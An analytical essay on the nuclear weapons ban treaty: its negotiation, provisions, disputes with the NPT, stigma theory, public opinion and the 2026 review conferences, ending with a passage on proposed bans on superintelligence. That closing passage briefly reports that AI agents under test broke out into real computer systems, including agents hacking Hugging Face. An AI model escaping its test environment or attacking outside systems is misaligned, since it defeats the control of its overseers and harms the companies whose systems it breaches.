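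Christopher Ford, an American official, accused the ban's supporters of "magical thinking" for believing it could lead to disarmament. Ritchie and Kmentt reply that hardly any supporter believes the treaty can do this alone, and that the treaty itself describes prohibition only as "an important contribution". They are right about what supporters claimed. But a strategy is hard to prove wrong if neither disarmament nor universal membership is its near-term test, and Ritchie and Kmentt concede that the treaty's effect on nuclear-armed states "remains to be seen". They also point out that no nuclear-armed state helped negotiate this treaty, whereas the major owners of chemical weapons helped negotiate the chemical weapons ban.

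The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of civil society groups, adopted the strategy and lobbied governments for it. Article 36 told an NPT meeting that ICAN's focus on a ban treaty had "changed the landscape". ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017. Austria and Mexico did much of the work on the government side. In 2014, the New Agenda Coalition (Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa) supplied a legal argument in a working paper on the "effective measures" toward disarmament that Article VI of the NPT requires.

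### The American paper to NATO

In August 2016 a United Nations working group recommended negotiating a ban. Arms Control Association's *Group Seeks Nuclear Ban Negotiations* reports that more than 100 countries supported the recommendation. The nuclear-armed states stayed away. Umbrella states attended but preferred a series of smaller practical steps, and Australia forced a vote to put its opposition on record. Anita Friedt, an American arms control official, said a ban would be "polarizing and unverifiable", according to Arms Control Association's *UN Weighs Nuclear Weapons Ban Talks* (2016).

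The General Assembly's disarmament committee was due to vote on 27 October. Ten days earlier, the United States sent its NATO allies a paper urging them to vote no and "not to merely abstain", and to stay out of negotiations if they began anyway. ICAN obtained the paper and described it in *US pressured NATO states to vote no to a ban* (2016).

The longest quotations from it are in the article by Hall, who worked for ICAN in Germany. American officials had identified at least nine possible treaty provisions on the working group's list that would directly affect extended deterrence, the promise to defend allies with nuclear weapons. An ally that joined might have to stop helping with nuclear planning and training. The US Navy could no longer refuse to say whether a visiting ship carried nuclear weapons, and American bombers could no longer fly missions to reassure allies. One member might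 feel obliged to block all of NATO's nuclear cooperation, which could "splinter Alliance consensus".

A reader's comment under Arms Control Law's *U.S. Pressured NATO States to Vote No to the Ban Treaty* (2016) quotes a U.S. warning that a ban could affect countries that did not join it. The effect could begin before the treaty entered into force, since signatories must avoid defeating a treaty's purpose.

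ICAN took the paper as proof that a ban would matter even without the nuclear-armed states, although the United States was publicly dismissing a ban as ineffective. The two American positions are compatible, because a treaty can make it harder for the United States to base weapons in Europe without removing a single Russian warhead. The paper was also meant to persuade, which gave the United States a reason to exaggerate. It drew on a list compiled by the working group, and PAX's *NATO and a nuclear ban* (2016) objected that the group had not judged the items on it.

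The paper is still good evidence that American officials expected a ban to cause them trouble. Nearly all the damage they described would come from allies joining the treaty or feeling bound by it. It therefore supports the campaigners' theory about alliances, but gives little reason to think that a ban would constrain the United States if its allies stayed out.

In the vote, 123 states supported negotiations, 38 opposed them and 16 abstained. The United States, Russia, France, the United Kingdom and Israel voted no. China, India and Pakistan abstained, and North Korea voted yes. Every NATO member voted no except the Netherlands, which abstained. At least seven states missed this vote but voted on everything else. Hall watched Afghanistan's delegate leave the room just before the vote and come back for the other resolutions.

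Even Norway, which had hosted the first humanitarian conference, voted no. Its foreign minister said in the government's *Norway votes against nuclear disarmament resolution in the UN* that a ban without support from any nuclear-armed state would not advance disarmament, and that Norway would not weaken NATO.

### Four weeks of negotiation

The full General Assembly approved the negotiations in December 2016 with resolution 71/258. Austria told the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent that it was one of the resolution's main sponsors. States negotiated the landmine and cluster munitions bans at conferences outside the United Nations, but they negotiated the nuclear ban in New York under a United Nations mandate. The negotiating conference met from 27 to 31 March and from 15 June to 7 July 2017, according to UNODA's *Treaty overview*.

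Elayne Whyte Gómez of Costa Rica, who presided over the negotiations, left out proposals that divided the participants. *Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Adopted* (Sanders-Zakre, 2017) reports that Cuba and Iran wanted explicit bans on financing nuclear weapons and on letting them pass through a party's territory, but Brazil and Mexico opposed these bans. Two days before the negotiations ended, some delegates tried to remove the right to withdraw, but Whyte Gómez kept it.

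The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part in the negotiations. Its parliament had pressed the government to join, and the government was also chairing an NPT meeting that year. On 7 July, the Netherlands insisted on a vote instead of adoption by consensus. The treaty passed with 122 votes in favor, the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining (UN News, *UN conference adopts treaty banning nuclear weapons*). The same day, the United States, the United Kingdom and France said in a joint statement that the treaty would not eliminate a single nuclear weapon.

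The treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021. By March 2026 it had 74 parties and 95 signatures, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026). ICAN's *TPNW First Review Conference* gives the dates of the treaty's first review as 30 November to 4 December 2026.

### What Article 1 forbids

Article 1 lists seven things that a party may never do "under any circumstances". Nearly all the states that adopted the treaty had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT, so some of these prohibitions changed little for them.

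| Clause | What the party may never do | What this adds to the NPT for a state without nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Develop, test, make, acquire, possess or stockpile nuclear weapons | Little |
| (b) | Transfer them, or control over them, to anyone | Little, since it has none |
| (c) | Receive them, or control over them | Nothing |
| (d) | Use them or threaten to use them | An explicit ban |
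| (e) | Assist, encourage or induce anyone to do what the treaty forbids | A broad new duty |
| (f) | Seek or receive help with anything the treaty forbids | The NPT covers only help with making them |
| (g) | Let anyone station, install or deploy them on its territory | A new duty |

Even the ban on stationing nuclear weapons was familiar to many governments, since 115 countries already belonged to regional nuclear-weapon-free zones. The treaty therefore requires almost no change in conduct from a typical African or Latin American party. The new duties would most affect umbrella states (those protected by an ally's nuclear weapons), which refused to join.

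Clause (g) rules out NATO's nuclear sharing, under which the United States keeps nuclear bombs in several allied countries, including Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. It is less clear whether a NATO member without such bombs could join the treaty. Chatham House (2021) thinks that belonging to an alliance with a deterrence policy is too vague to count as a threat under clause (d). Clause (e) is the harder problem, because a government that endorses a nuclear deterrence strategy could be encouraging its ally to possess the weapons.

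A Harvard study cited by Chatham House concludes that a party would have to give up the protection of its ally's nuclear weapons but could stay in the alliance. PAX also argued before the negotiations that a ban need not prevent joint military operations. *Responding to the “Ban”*, published on Ford's website, New Paradigms Forum, considers the broadest reading, under which the clause could forbid any security relationship with a country that relies partly on nuclear weapons.

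The Harvard reading fits the text better, since the clause forbids help with prohibited activities, not alliances as such. But the treaty has no equivalent of Article 21 of the cluster munitions ban, which expressly permits joint operations with non-parties, so a cautious ally has less assurance that such operations are allowed. Politics may matter more than the wording because, as Chatham House observes, NATO members could use disputes unrelated to nuclear weapons to punish an ally for joining the treaty.

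The treaty allows no reservations. A party may withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, but must wait 12 months, twice as long as under the Mine Ban Treaty. Both treaties restrict withdrawal during a war.

### How a nuclear-armed state could join

One of the two ways a nuclear-armed state can join under Article 4 is to destroy its weapons first. A state that does this must help an international authority verify that it has irreversibly ended its nuclear program. This procedure covers only states that had nuclear weapons after 7 July 2017, so South Africa, which dismantled its arsenal around 1990, could join like any other state without nuclear weapons.

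Alternatively, a state can join while it still has nuclear weapons. It must immediately take them out of operational service and, within 60 days, submit a plan with deadlines for destroying them and dismantling or converting the facilities that made them. The authority negotiates the plan with that state, and the other parties then approve it. At their first meeting, in June 2022, the parties set a ten-year limit for destroying the weapons. A state that hosts another country's nuclear weapons can also join first, but must have them removed within 90 days.

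Both routes require an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs. The agreement must provide credible assurance that the state is not diverting declared nuclear material to weapons or hiding other nuclear material.

The treaty leaves it to the parties to decide later which body or bodies will negotiate and verify disarmament. At their 2022 meeting, they decided to keep discussing the matter, noting that the treaty did not yet require a decision. If a nuclear-armed state joined before they had chosen, the UN Secretary-General would have to call a special meeting.

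This gap exists partly because the nuclear-armed states did not take part in the negotiations. Negotiators could hardly design inspections for those states' arsenals without them, and inspecting North Korea would be a different task from inspecting the United States. But the Netherlands called the draft "in essence, not verifiable", and that objection is more serious for nuclear weapons than it was for landmines, because a state that hid a few warheads could threaten a disarmed rival, while hiding a few thousand mines would gain it little. A nuclear-armed government is unlikely to disarm under a treaty that does not settle how its rivals will be inspected.

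In an October 2023 letter quoted by Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, the Dutch government found "no substantial progress" on verification and said it would stop observing the parties' meetings. The gap in verification has had no practical consequence so far, since no nuclear-armed state has tried to join the treaty.

### Victims and contaminated land

Articles 6 and 7 apply the humanitarian approach of the earlier bans to nuclear weapons. Each party must provide medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support to people under its jurisdiction who were harmed by the use or testing of nuclear weapons, and help them take part in social and economic life. It must also take "necessary and appropriate measures" to clean up contaminated areas. The parties describe these as the first such provisions in any nuclear weapons treaty.

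The duty to help victims falls first on the state where they live, even if another state caused the harm. Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union tested its bombs, and Kiribati, where Britain and the United States tested theirs, are both parties. Other parties "in a position to do so" must help affected parties. Article 7 also makes any party that has used or tested nuclear weapons responsible for providing adequate assistance. None of the states that carried out those tests has joined, so the article does not bind them.

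As with mine clearance, a party to the treaty can treat survivors and monitor contaminated land whatever Russia or the United States decides. But the countries with the most damage to pay for are outside the treaty, so the affected states have to raise the money elsewhere.

### The dispute over the NPT

Opponents argue that the ban weakens the system for detecting secret weapons programs. Article 3 requires a party without nuclear weapons to have a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, the same minimum as under the NPT. It does not require the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to look for undeclared activity. Sweden and Switzerland wanted a reference to the protocol, but Brazil refused to make a voluntary agreement compulsory. The Netherlands complained when explaining its vote that the draft's standard would not let the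 IAEA conclude that a country had no undeclared activities.

The negotiators missed a chance to raise the minimum safeguards standard, but they did not lower it. Article 3 also requires each party to keep any safeguards obligations it has when the treaty takes effect for it, so a state that has already accepted the Additional Protocol may not drop it. In this respect the ban is slightly stricter than the NPT. The United States nevertheless wrote to the ban's supporters in October 2020, asking them to withdraw and telling them that the treaty "turns back the clock on verification", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. urges countries to withdraw from U.N. treaty banning nuclear weapons* (2020).

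A second complaint concerns Article 18 of the ban, which preserves a party's obligations under existing agreements "where those obligations are consistent with the Treaty". Critics read these words as placing the ban above the NPT. The first draft had referred to the NPT by name, and the final wording was one reason Singapore abstained. A Swiss government report in 2018 found no legal conflict between the two treaties. A conflict seems unlikely, because the NPT does not oblige anyone to possess, host or threaten to use nuclear weapons. Article 18 is more likely to conflict with commitments within a nuclear alliance.

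The political objection, that the ban could weaken the NPT, is more serious. The five nuclear-weapon states say in a joint statement, quoted in Toda Peace Institute's *The Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty*, that the ban "contradicts and risks undermining" the NPT. The Dutch delegation predicted "competition and fragmentation", since the ban has its own review meetings and the NPT contains the only disarmament obligations that bind those five states. Chatham House adds that a government might someday treat the ban as an alternative to the NPT, taking credit for joining it while avoiding the stricter safeguards that have developed around the NPT.

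Supporters answer that the ban carries out Article VI of the NPT. At their 2022 meeting, the ban's parties called the NPT the "cornerstone" of disarmament and non-proliferation and promised to keep working within it. A state that left the NPT and relied on the ban instead would gain little freedom, since the ban also forbids it to build nuclear weapons, requires IAEA safeguards and takes longer to leave. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, an analysis based on interviews with campaigners and officials, finds that fears for the NPT are often overstated.

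Before the 2016 vote, France, the United Kingdom and the United States warned that a ban would make consensus at the next NPT review conference "impossible", though that consensus depended partly on their own agreement. Hall suspected a veiled threat, although another American official promised that the United States would continue to honor the NPT.

### Objecting to a customary rule

NATO governments also wanted to ensure that the ban could never bind them as customary law. On 20 September 2017, the day the treaty opened for signature, they declared that they "would not accept any argument" that the ban reflected or contributed to customary law. Chatham House calls such detail on international law unusual in a NATO statement, and thinks it shows how much the question worried the allies.

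They had some reason to worry about the treaty's wording. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that using nuclear weapons would generally be contrary to the laws of war, but it could not decide whether this held in an extreme case of self-defense, when a state's survival was at stake. The treaty's preamble states that any use would be contrary to those laws, with no exception for such a case.

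Nuclear-armed states and their allies have a strong legal defense against a customary rule banning nuclear weapons. Such a rule may fail to form if the states it specially affects reject it, and they have a good claim to be specially affected. Supporters of the ban could reply that fallout would affect every country. Even if that argument succeeded and a rule formed, states that had persistently objected would be exempt. In *The NATO Brussels Communiqué*, Grant (2021), a former State Department adviser, points to NATO's 2021 summit, where the allies again denied that the treaty had changed customary law.

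The Strategist's *The path from nuclear prohibition to disarmament* argues that the prohibition could still become customary international law if practice and expectations change. At least some of the governments now objecting would probably have to stop first. Chatham House suggests that NATO repeat its objection from time to time, because international law does not specify how often a persistent objector must object.

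## Whether the nuclear ban has stigmatized nuclear weapons

A stigma against using nuclear weapons existed decades before the TPNW, so the treaty does not explain why no state has used one in war since 1945. Its supporters hoped to go further and make it discreditable to own nuclear weapons or to depend on an ally's. The older stigma suggests how states without the weapons might do this, and why it is likely to be harder than stigmatizing their use.

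### How the taboo on use arose

The taboo Tannenwald describes against using nuclear weapons first barely existed in 1945. Shortly after the war, about 86 percent of Americans approved of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and American air planners expected to drop atomic bombs on cities in any future war.

Two decisions in the 1940s began to set the atomic bomb apart from other weapons. President Truman gave custody of it to a civilian commission instead of the military and reserved the decision to use it for the president. In 1948 a United Nations commission defined a new category, weapons of mass destruction, which grouped atomic bombs with lethal chemical and biological weapons. After that, anyone who wanted to treat a small atomic bomb as an ordinary munition had to argue against an official definition.

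Protest movements probably did more to stigmatize nuclear weapons. In 1950, by Tannenwald's account, 500 million people signed the Stockholm petition, a communist-led peace council's call to ban the bomb. After the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1954, people in many countries realized that fallout could reach them even without a war. Scientists had already found radioactive strontium in animal bones and milk products. As peace groups publicized the danger, people came to see nuclear weapons less as very large bombs and more as poison.

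The Eisenhower administration fought this change. "Somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo," Secretary of State Dulles told the National Security Council in October 1953. That month the administration decided that nuclear weapons would be as available as other munitions, and Dulles spent the next few years arguing in public that the line between nuclear and conventional weapons was false. By May 1957 he had concluded that world opinion would not yet accept the general use of nuclear weapons in local wars. He thought using them would make the United States look like "a ruthless military power". A year later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended nuclear tests under public pressure.

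Dulles is a more credible witness to the taboo than any campaigner because he wanted to get rid of it. The stigma constrained a government that rejected it, and the TPNW's designers hope to repeat that effect. But they have less help than there was in the 1950s, when the Soviet Union, which had a larger army and depended less on nuclear weapons, promoted the same stigma for its own purposes, and the United States was competing with the Soviets for international approval.

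### Taboo or prudence

Sceptics think fear of the consequences is enough to explain non-use. Tannenwald discusses the political scientist Scott Sagan's version of this argument, for which he prefers the term "tradition of nonuse". In his account, a government that uses a nuclear weapon sets a precedent that others may later follow against it, and a government can see this danger without believing that nuclear use is wrong.

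Tannenwald replies that American leaders spoke of a taboo and felt bound by it, even when they did not share it. She also points to the neutron bomb, a warhead with less blast and more radiation than existing ones, which was arguably an improvement under the traditional rules of just war. Protesters feared that it would make nuclear weapons seem more usable, and in the late 1970s President Carter did not put it into production. Public opposition stopped the weapon when no military calculation required it, although a sceptic could call this prudence too.

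Outside the United States, prudence explains several of Tannenwald's own cases better than a taboo does. The Soviet Union pledged in 1982 never to use nuclear weapons first, when it had powerful conventional forces. Russia dropped the pledge in 1993, after those forces had declined, and in 2000 its leaders announced that they might answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons. India adopted a no-first-use policy in 1999, while Pakistan, with a much weaker army, refused to sign a joint pledge. These governments gave up first use when their conventional forces were strong enough to do without it. Israel is a partial exception. The historian Avner Cohen argues that its leaders' reluctance to consider nuclear weapons in the wars of 1967 and 1973 was partly moral, although they often saw the country's survival as being at stake.

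Tannenwald accepts that the taboo is probably not universal. World Politics Review's *The Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Is Already Working* notes that she has questioned whether it is "vanishing". The article also mentions Russia's repeated hints that it might use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. Russia has not done so, but this doesn't favor either explanation, since both predict it.

The taboo on using nuclear weapons let governments keep their whole arsenals, and for the ban this is the most important fact about it. The taboo became established in Washington in the 1960s, once officials had accepted that nuclear weapons were for deterring an enemy rather than fighting one. Tannenwald thinks it even made deterrence between the superpowers more stable. The TPNW's supporters have to discredit deterrence itself, so they are attacking the belief that made the taboo acceptable to the governments it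 restrained.

### Weapons that bring status

Sauer and Reveraert (2018), in *The potential stigmatizing effect of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, examine whether the treaty could stigmatize nuclear weapons. They start from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who defined a stigma as an attribute that is "deeply discrediting". In his account, stigma works on people who share the beliefs of those who judge them. A thief who is proud of stealing, for example, may not feel the disapproval.

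Nuclear-armed states are mostly proud of their arsenals. Boris Johnson wrote as mayor of London that Britain would become "a kind of military capon" if it gave up its nuclear submarines. Charles de Gaulle saw the bomb as a symbol of French independence. The NPT reinforces this view because the five states it recognizes as nuclear powers are also the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Sauer and Reveraert observe that the NPT has helped to stigmatize North Korea for acquiring nuclear weapons outside the rules, not for failing to disarm.

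They also question campaigners' habit of talking about stigmatizing the weapons while avoiding talk of the states that own them. Officials from those states prefer it that way. But the campaigners' own theory is that stigma will change what the owners do, so the disapproval has to be directed at the owners. Ireland or Mexico would then have to treat France somewhat like North Korea, and neither has shown any wish to.

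Another difficulty is that, according to the sociologists Bruce Link and Jo Phelan, a group can stigmatize another only if it has power over it. The states that wrote the TPNW are numerous but have little power over Washington or Moscow. Sauer and Reveraert reply that nuclear weapons get part of their power from what people believe about them, so they would lose their prestige if enough people came to see them as a liability. This is possible, since Americans' approval of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombings fell from 86 percent in 1945 to slightly more than half in 1994, by Tannenwald's figures. But that decline took half a century, and the United States kept its nuclear weapons throughout.

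In practice, Sauer and Reveraert hope for something more modest, a new public debate in the nuclear-armed democracies and their allies, which might then speed up disarmament. They made this forecast only a year after negotiators adopted the treaty, and there are now eight years of evidence to check it against.

### Members and arsenals

When the treaty's first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, it had 75 parties and another 26 signatories, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Those 101 states are a majority of the world's countries. But membership has nearly stopped growing. Kuramitsu (2025), in *TPNW States Confront Escalating Nuclear Dangers*, counted 73 parties in the spring of 2025, of which only 55 attended that year's meeting. At least 21 of the 122 states that voted to adopt the text have not signed it, including Sweden, which has joined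 NATO.

The treaty's 75 parties are about 39 percent of the UN's members, more than the one-third at which Finnemore and Sikkink expected a norm to start spreading by itself. That has not happened. The most likely reason is that nearly all the parties had already given up nuclear weapons under the NPT, so the remaining governments learn little from each new ratification about whether they could do without nuclear protection.

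The number of warheads has fallen since the treaty's adoption, from about 15,000 in Sauer and Reveraert's article to a little over 12,000, but the treaty probably had nothing to do with it. The United States and Russia have been dismantling warheads that their forces retired after the Cold War. *Japan to Skip Nuclear Ban Treaty Review* (Asagiri, 2026) quotes an estimate by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that the two countries still own about 86 percent of the world's total. The president of the UN General Assembly told the review conference that the global stockpile will probably grow. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, leaving them without a binding limit for the first time since 1972.

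Leaders' statements about nuclear weapons have changed little either. On 19 November 2026 Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed the formula Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on in 1985, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They were condemning nuclear war, not the weapons themselves, so the formula belongs to the old taboo against using them. In his opening remarks Xi went further, saying that the weapons "must be completely banned and thoroughly destroyed". He had used similar words in 2017, and China has long supported abolition in principle, but it has not joined the ban.

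### Allies who stopped observing

The strongest early evidence of the treaty's influence was that three NATO members, Belgium, Germany and Norway, sent observers to the parties' first two meetings. Observers accept no obligation, but Belgium and Germany host American nuclear bombs, and both governments thought it worth being seen at a meeting of states that want such bombs removed. In 2016 the United States had feared that a ban would divide its allies in this way.

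The division did not last. None of the three attended the third meeting, in March 2025. Albania was the only NATO member to come, and it left after the first day. Kuramitsu cites a report in the *Chugoku Shimbun*, Hiroshima's local newspaper, in which a NATO diplomat said the members had consulted one another and decided to stay away.

During the same week, President Macron said that France was open to discussing with its European partners how its nuclear weapons might protect them too. The Trump administration had given them reason to doubt the American guarantee, and European governments began to discuss a second nuclear protector rather than rely less on nuclear weapons as the treaty's supporters would wish. The treaty had made allies slightly uncomfortable about ignoring the parties' meetings, but once they felt threatened, attending became more awkward than staying away.

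Allied governments still had little involvement in the 2026 review conference. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) lists the NATO countries, South Korea, Australia and Japan as absent. But the deputy speaker of Australia's lower house took part as an observer, according to a newsletter by the Japanese campaigner Akira Kawasaki (2026).

### Whether public support can withstand a government's arguments

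A nuclear-armed state's own citizens might be able to shame it even if foreign governments cannot. Many Americans like the idea of a ban when they first hear of it. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022), in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, tested how firm that support is. They surveyed 1,219 Americans and compared people who received no argument with people who received one of four messages against joining the treaty. Three of the messages gave reasons that American officials have used against the treaty, and the fourth relied on the opinion of a social group.

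Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, reran the analysis with the original data and found no error that undermined it. They also separated the results for men and women. Without any message, about 58 percent of men and 72 percent of women supported joining. The table gives the percentage-point change in support after each message.

| Message against joining | Everyone | Men | Women |
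|---|---|---|---|
| The ban is weakly enforced and verified | −19.1 | −17.1 | −21.9 |
| The country needs its weapons against other nuclear powers | −17.0 | −7.5 | −27.6 |
| A social group opposes joining | −10.4 | −4.2 | −17.6 |
| The ban would undermine the NPT | −8.4 | +2.9 | −20.0 |

The standard errors are about 4.5 points, so the two largest effects are clear and the smallest is doubtful. Daarstad and her colleagues read +2.9 as a sign that the NPT argument made men more favorable to the treaty, but an effect that small could easily be chance. Democrats responded most to the complaint about weak enforcement, and Republicans to the security argument.

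Before the messages, support was probably around 65 percent overall. Either of the two strongest arguments would bring it to just under half. That is the effect of a single message, and a president who seriously opposed joining could send many more. But the participants heard no reply to the arguments, and campaigners would answer them in a real debate.

None of the messages in the experiment did much to change what people thought of nuclear weapons themselves, which is better news for those campaigners. Americans who turned against the treaty did not come to like the weapons more, and their dislike of the weapons seems older and firmer than their support for the treaty. Herzog and colleagues nevertheless conclude that majority support for immediate disarmament is "far from assured", even if most Americans would like to eliminate the weapons eventually.

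Japan is a harder case for the idea that public opinion will change a government's position. It is the only country to have suffered nuclear attack, and in a survey the same three researchers published in 2020, about three quarters of Japanese respondents wanted their country to join the treaty. In 2024 Nihon Hidankyo, which represents survivors of the atomic bombings, won the Nobel Peace Prize. Despite strong domestic pressure, the government did not send observers to the March 2025 meeting.

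Japan also declined to observe the 2026 review conference, although the conference's president, Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa, had stressed the importance of its presence. Foreign Minister Toshimitsu Motegi argued that a world without nuclear weapons requires the involvement of the states that have them, according to News On Japan's *Japan Declines to Attend Nuclear Disarmament Conference as Observer*. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government is considering an emergency exception to the last of Japan's Three Non-Nuclear Principles, which are not to possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them into the country.

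The debate over that exception shows that nuclear weapons carry some stigma in Japan, since its leaders have to argue for the exception and are presenting it as a measure for emergencies only. But the principles date from the 1960s, so the TPNW did not create the stigma behind them. The Japanese public overwhelmingly dislikes nuclear weapons, but this has not stopped the government from moving closer to them. Voters can favor a ban and still choose their government for other reasons, and a government that fears China or North Korea may decide to accept their disapproval.

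### Companies and lenders

The campaigners at Article 36 had also expected a ban to make investors uneasy. Some investors exclude companies that help make nuclear weapons, but such pressure has less leverage here than it had with cluster munitions.

Textron gave up its cluster bomb after foreign orders became hard to fill. A company that builds nuclear missiles or submarines normally has one customer, its own government, and could not lawfully sell finished nuclear weapons abroad. That government can pay in advance, and pay more if private capital becomes scarce. In China, Russia and North Korea, the state controls the arms industry, so foreign investors have little to withdraw.

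If more banks adopted exclusion policies, that would be good evidence that bankers stigmatize nuclear weapons, but weak evidence of any effect on arsenals unless the policies delayed a weapon or made a government abandon one. The Arms Control Association's *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), however, describes government spending on nuclear weapons as "skyrocketing" over the treaty's first five years.

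### Pressure that only democracies feel

Critics of the ban have long worried that it might put more pressure on democracies than on their authoritarian rivals. Campaigners can march in London, question ministers in Paris and lobby Congress, but they can do very little of this in Moscow, Beijing or Pyongyang. If stigma works mainly through public debate, it could lead Britain or France to disarm, or Germany to have American bombs removed from its territory, while Russia kept its whole arsenal.

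Supporters would find the premise hard to reject, since Sauer and Reveraert themselves expect the debate to begin in the democracies. The history of the nuclear taboo also supports the premise. Tannenwald acknowledges that the Soviet Union promoted a stigma on nuclear weapons in the 1950s because it would restrain the United States more than itself. China's leaders joined the Stockholm petition partly because they hoped to discourage an American nuclear attack in Korea.

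China illustrates the problem. Xi can call for a complete ban in front of Trump and Putin without risk, because no opposition party or independent newspaper in China can ask why the country is adding to its arsenal. A British prime minister who made the same speech would have to answer questions about it in Parliament.

In the ban's defense, autocracies care at least somewhat about their reputations. In the 1960s, states that belonged to neither Cold War bloc used their new majority in the UN General Assembly to press both superpowers on nuclear arms, and the Soviet Union spent years presenting itself as the more peaceful of the two. The danger the critics describe is also still hypothetical. No democracy has given up a nuclear weapon, or an ally's nuclear protection, because of the TPNW. The treaty's pressure in Europe has been too weak to create an imbalance with Russia.

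The objection would become serious if the treaty began to succeed. Each concession by a democracy would make the next one harder to defend at home, unless Russia and China matched it. Its government would then want a verified agreement that also binds its rivals, as Cold War negotiators did, and the TPNW cannot provide one while Russia and China stay outside it.

### Two review conferences in 2026

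The parties to the NPT and the TPNW held separate review conferences in New York in 2026. The NPT has 191 parties, and their conference needed consensus to adopt a final document. It ended on 22 May after four weeks without one, as the previous two NPT review conferences had.

*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) describes the final obstacle to consensus as a sentence declaring that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on keeping the sentence, but Iran refused and objected that negotiators had removed an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw that consensus was impossible and never put the draft forward.

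In 2016 the United States, Britain and France warned that a nuclear ban would make agreement at NPT conferences impossible. The conferences have not reached agreement since then, but for other reasons. Russia blocked agreement in 2022 over references to a Ukrainian nuclear power plant that its troops had occupied. The 2015 conference failed because of a dispute about the Middle East, two years before the ban existed.

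The ban seems to have caused less trouble than its opponents predicted. The last draft of the 2026 review conference's outcome document still mentioned the TPNW, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), and the American delegate said the United States had been ready to accept that draft. In 2020 the United States had been asking the treaty's members to withdraw from it. Mentioning the treaty creates no obligations, so this may mean only that the United States no longer considers it much of a threat.

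The five nuclear powers quarreled over almost everything else but, according to Flatoff and Kimball, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the text. The final draft no longer included criticism of the expansion and modernization of arsenals, or passages on no first use, a successor to New START and the sharing of nuclear weapons with allies.

The first draft included the principle that the NPT's indefinite extension did not entitle anyone to possess nuclear weapons indefinitely. This is a mild version of what the TPNW's supporters believe, and all five governments are already committed on paper to eventual disarmament. If possession had become shameful, they would have found it difficult to have the sentence removed, but they did so without visible embarrassment. The New Agenda Coalition, six states that had helped prepare the way for the ban, could only express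 disappointment at how little flexibility the nuclear powers had shown.

The TPNW's five-day review conference went far more smoothly. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that the parties adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus on 4 December. In the declaration, quoted in Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), they challenged "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and called nuclear weapons a threat to the security of every state. They also expressed alarm that other governments were relying more on deterrence and modernizing their arsenals.

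Agreement was easy partly because no party has nuclear weapons to defend. The nuclear powers' participation affected the outcome of the NPT conference, whereas the TPNW conference showed what the other states can agree on without them. Rejecting deterrence still matters because it addresses the nuclear powers' strongest justification for their weapons. But none of the parties controls deterrence policy, and the governments that do had no need to respond.

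The parties' most practical decision was to set up an international mechanism for helping people harmed by the use and testing of nuclear weapons. They put off creating a trust fund to pay for that help over the longer term, although they had been preparing for one since before their March 2025 meeting. Even a well-funded scheme would leave out some of the people who spoke for it in New York. Karina Lester, an Aboriginal Australian whose father was blinded by British nuclear tests in South Australia, told Democracy Now! that her community still feels the effects of the tests. Britain and Australia have not joined the treaty, so it does not oblige them to help her.

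Libby Flatoff spoke at the conference for the Arms Control Association, an ally of the treaty. She credited the treaty with reinforcing norms against nuclear threats, use and testing, but told the delegates that it "has not put adequate pressure on the nuclear weapon states". She asked the parties to press the United States, Russia and China to freeze the size of their forces, and to push Washington and Moscow toward a successor to New START. Both steps would require agreements between rivals, and the states that created the ban had grown tired of waiting for such agreements.

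## AI agreements proposed without waiting for the United States and China

As of early December 2026, no governments are negotiating a treaty to ban superintelligence. About two dozen governments have signed declarations calling for tighter control of advanced AI, and Singapore has suggested a UN framework convention, but neither the declarations nor the convention would ban superintelligence. Campaigners, researchers and individual legislators have proposed a ban, and some of them want middle powers to begin without the United States and China, much as supporters of the weapons bans began without the main owners of the weapons.

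### The September call

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, Finland and Norway led a joint call for control of frontier models, the most capable AI systems. AI agents had recently broken out of tests and into real computer systems. In one case that summer, agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. The text, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

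1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, which must include testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organizations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise.
3. UN members should "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

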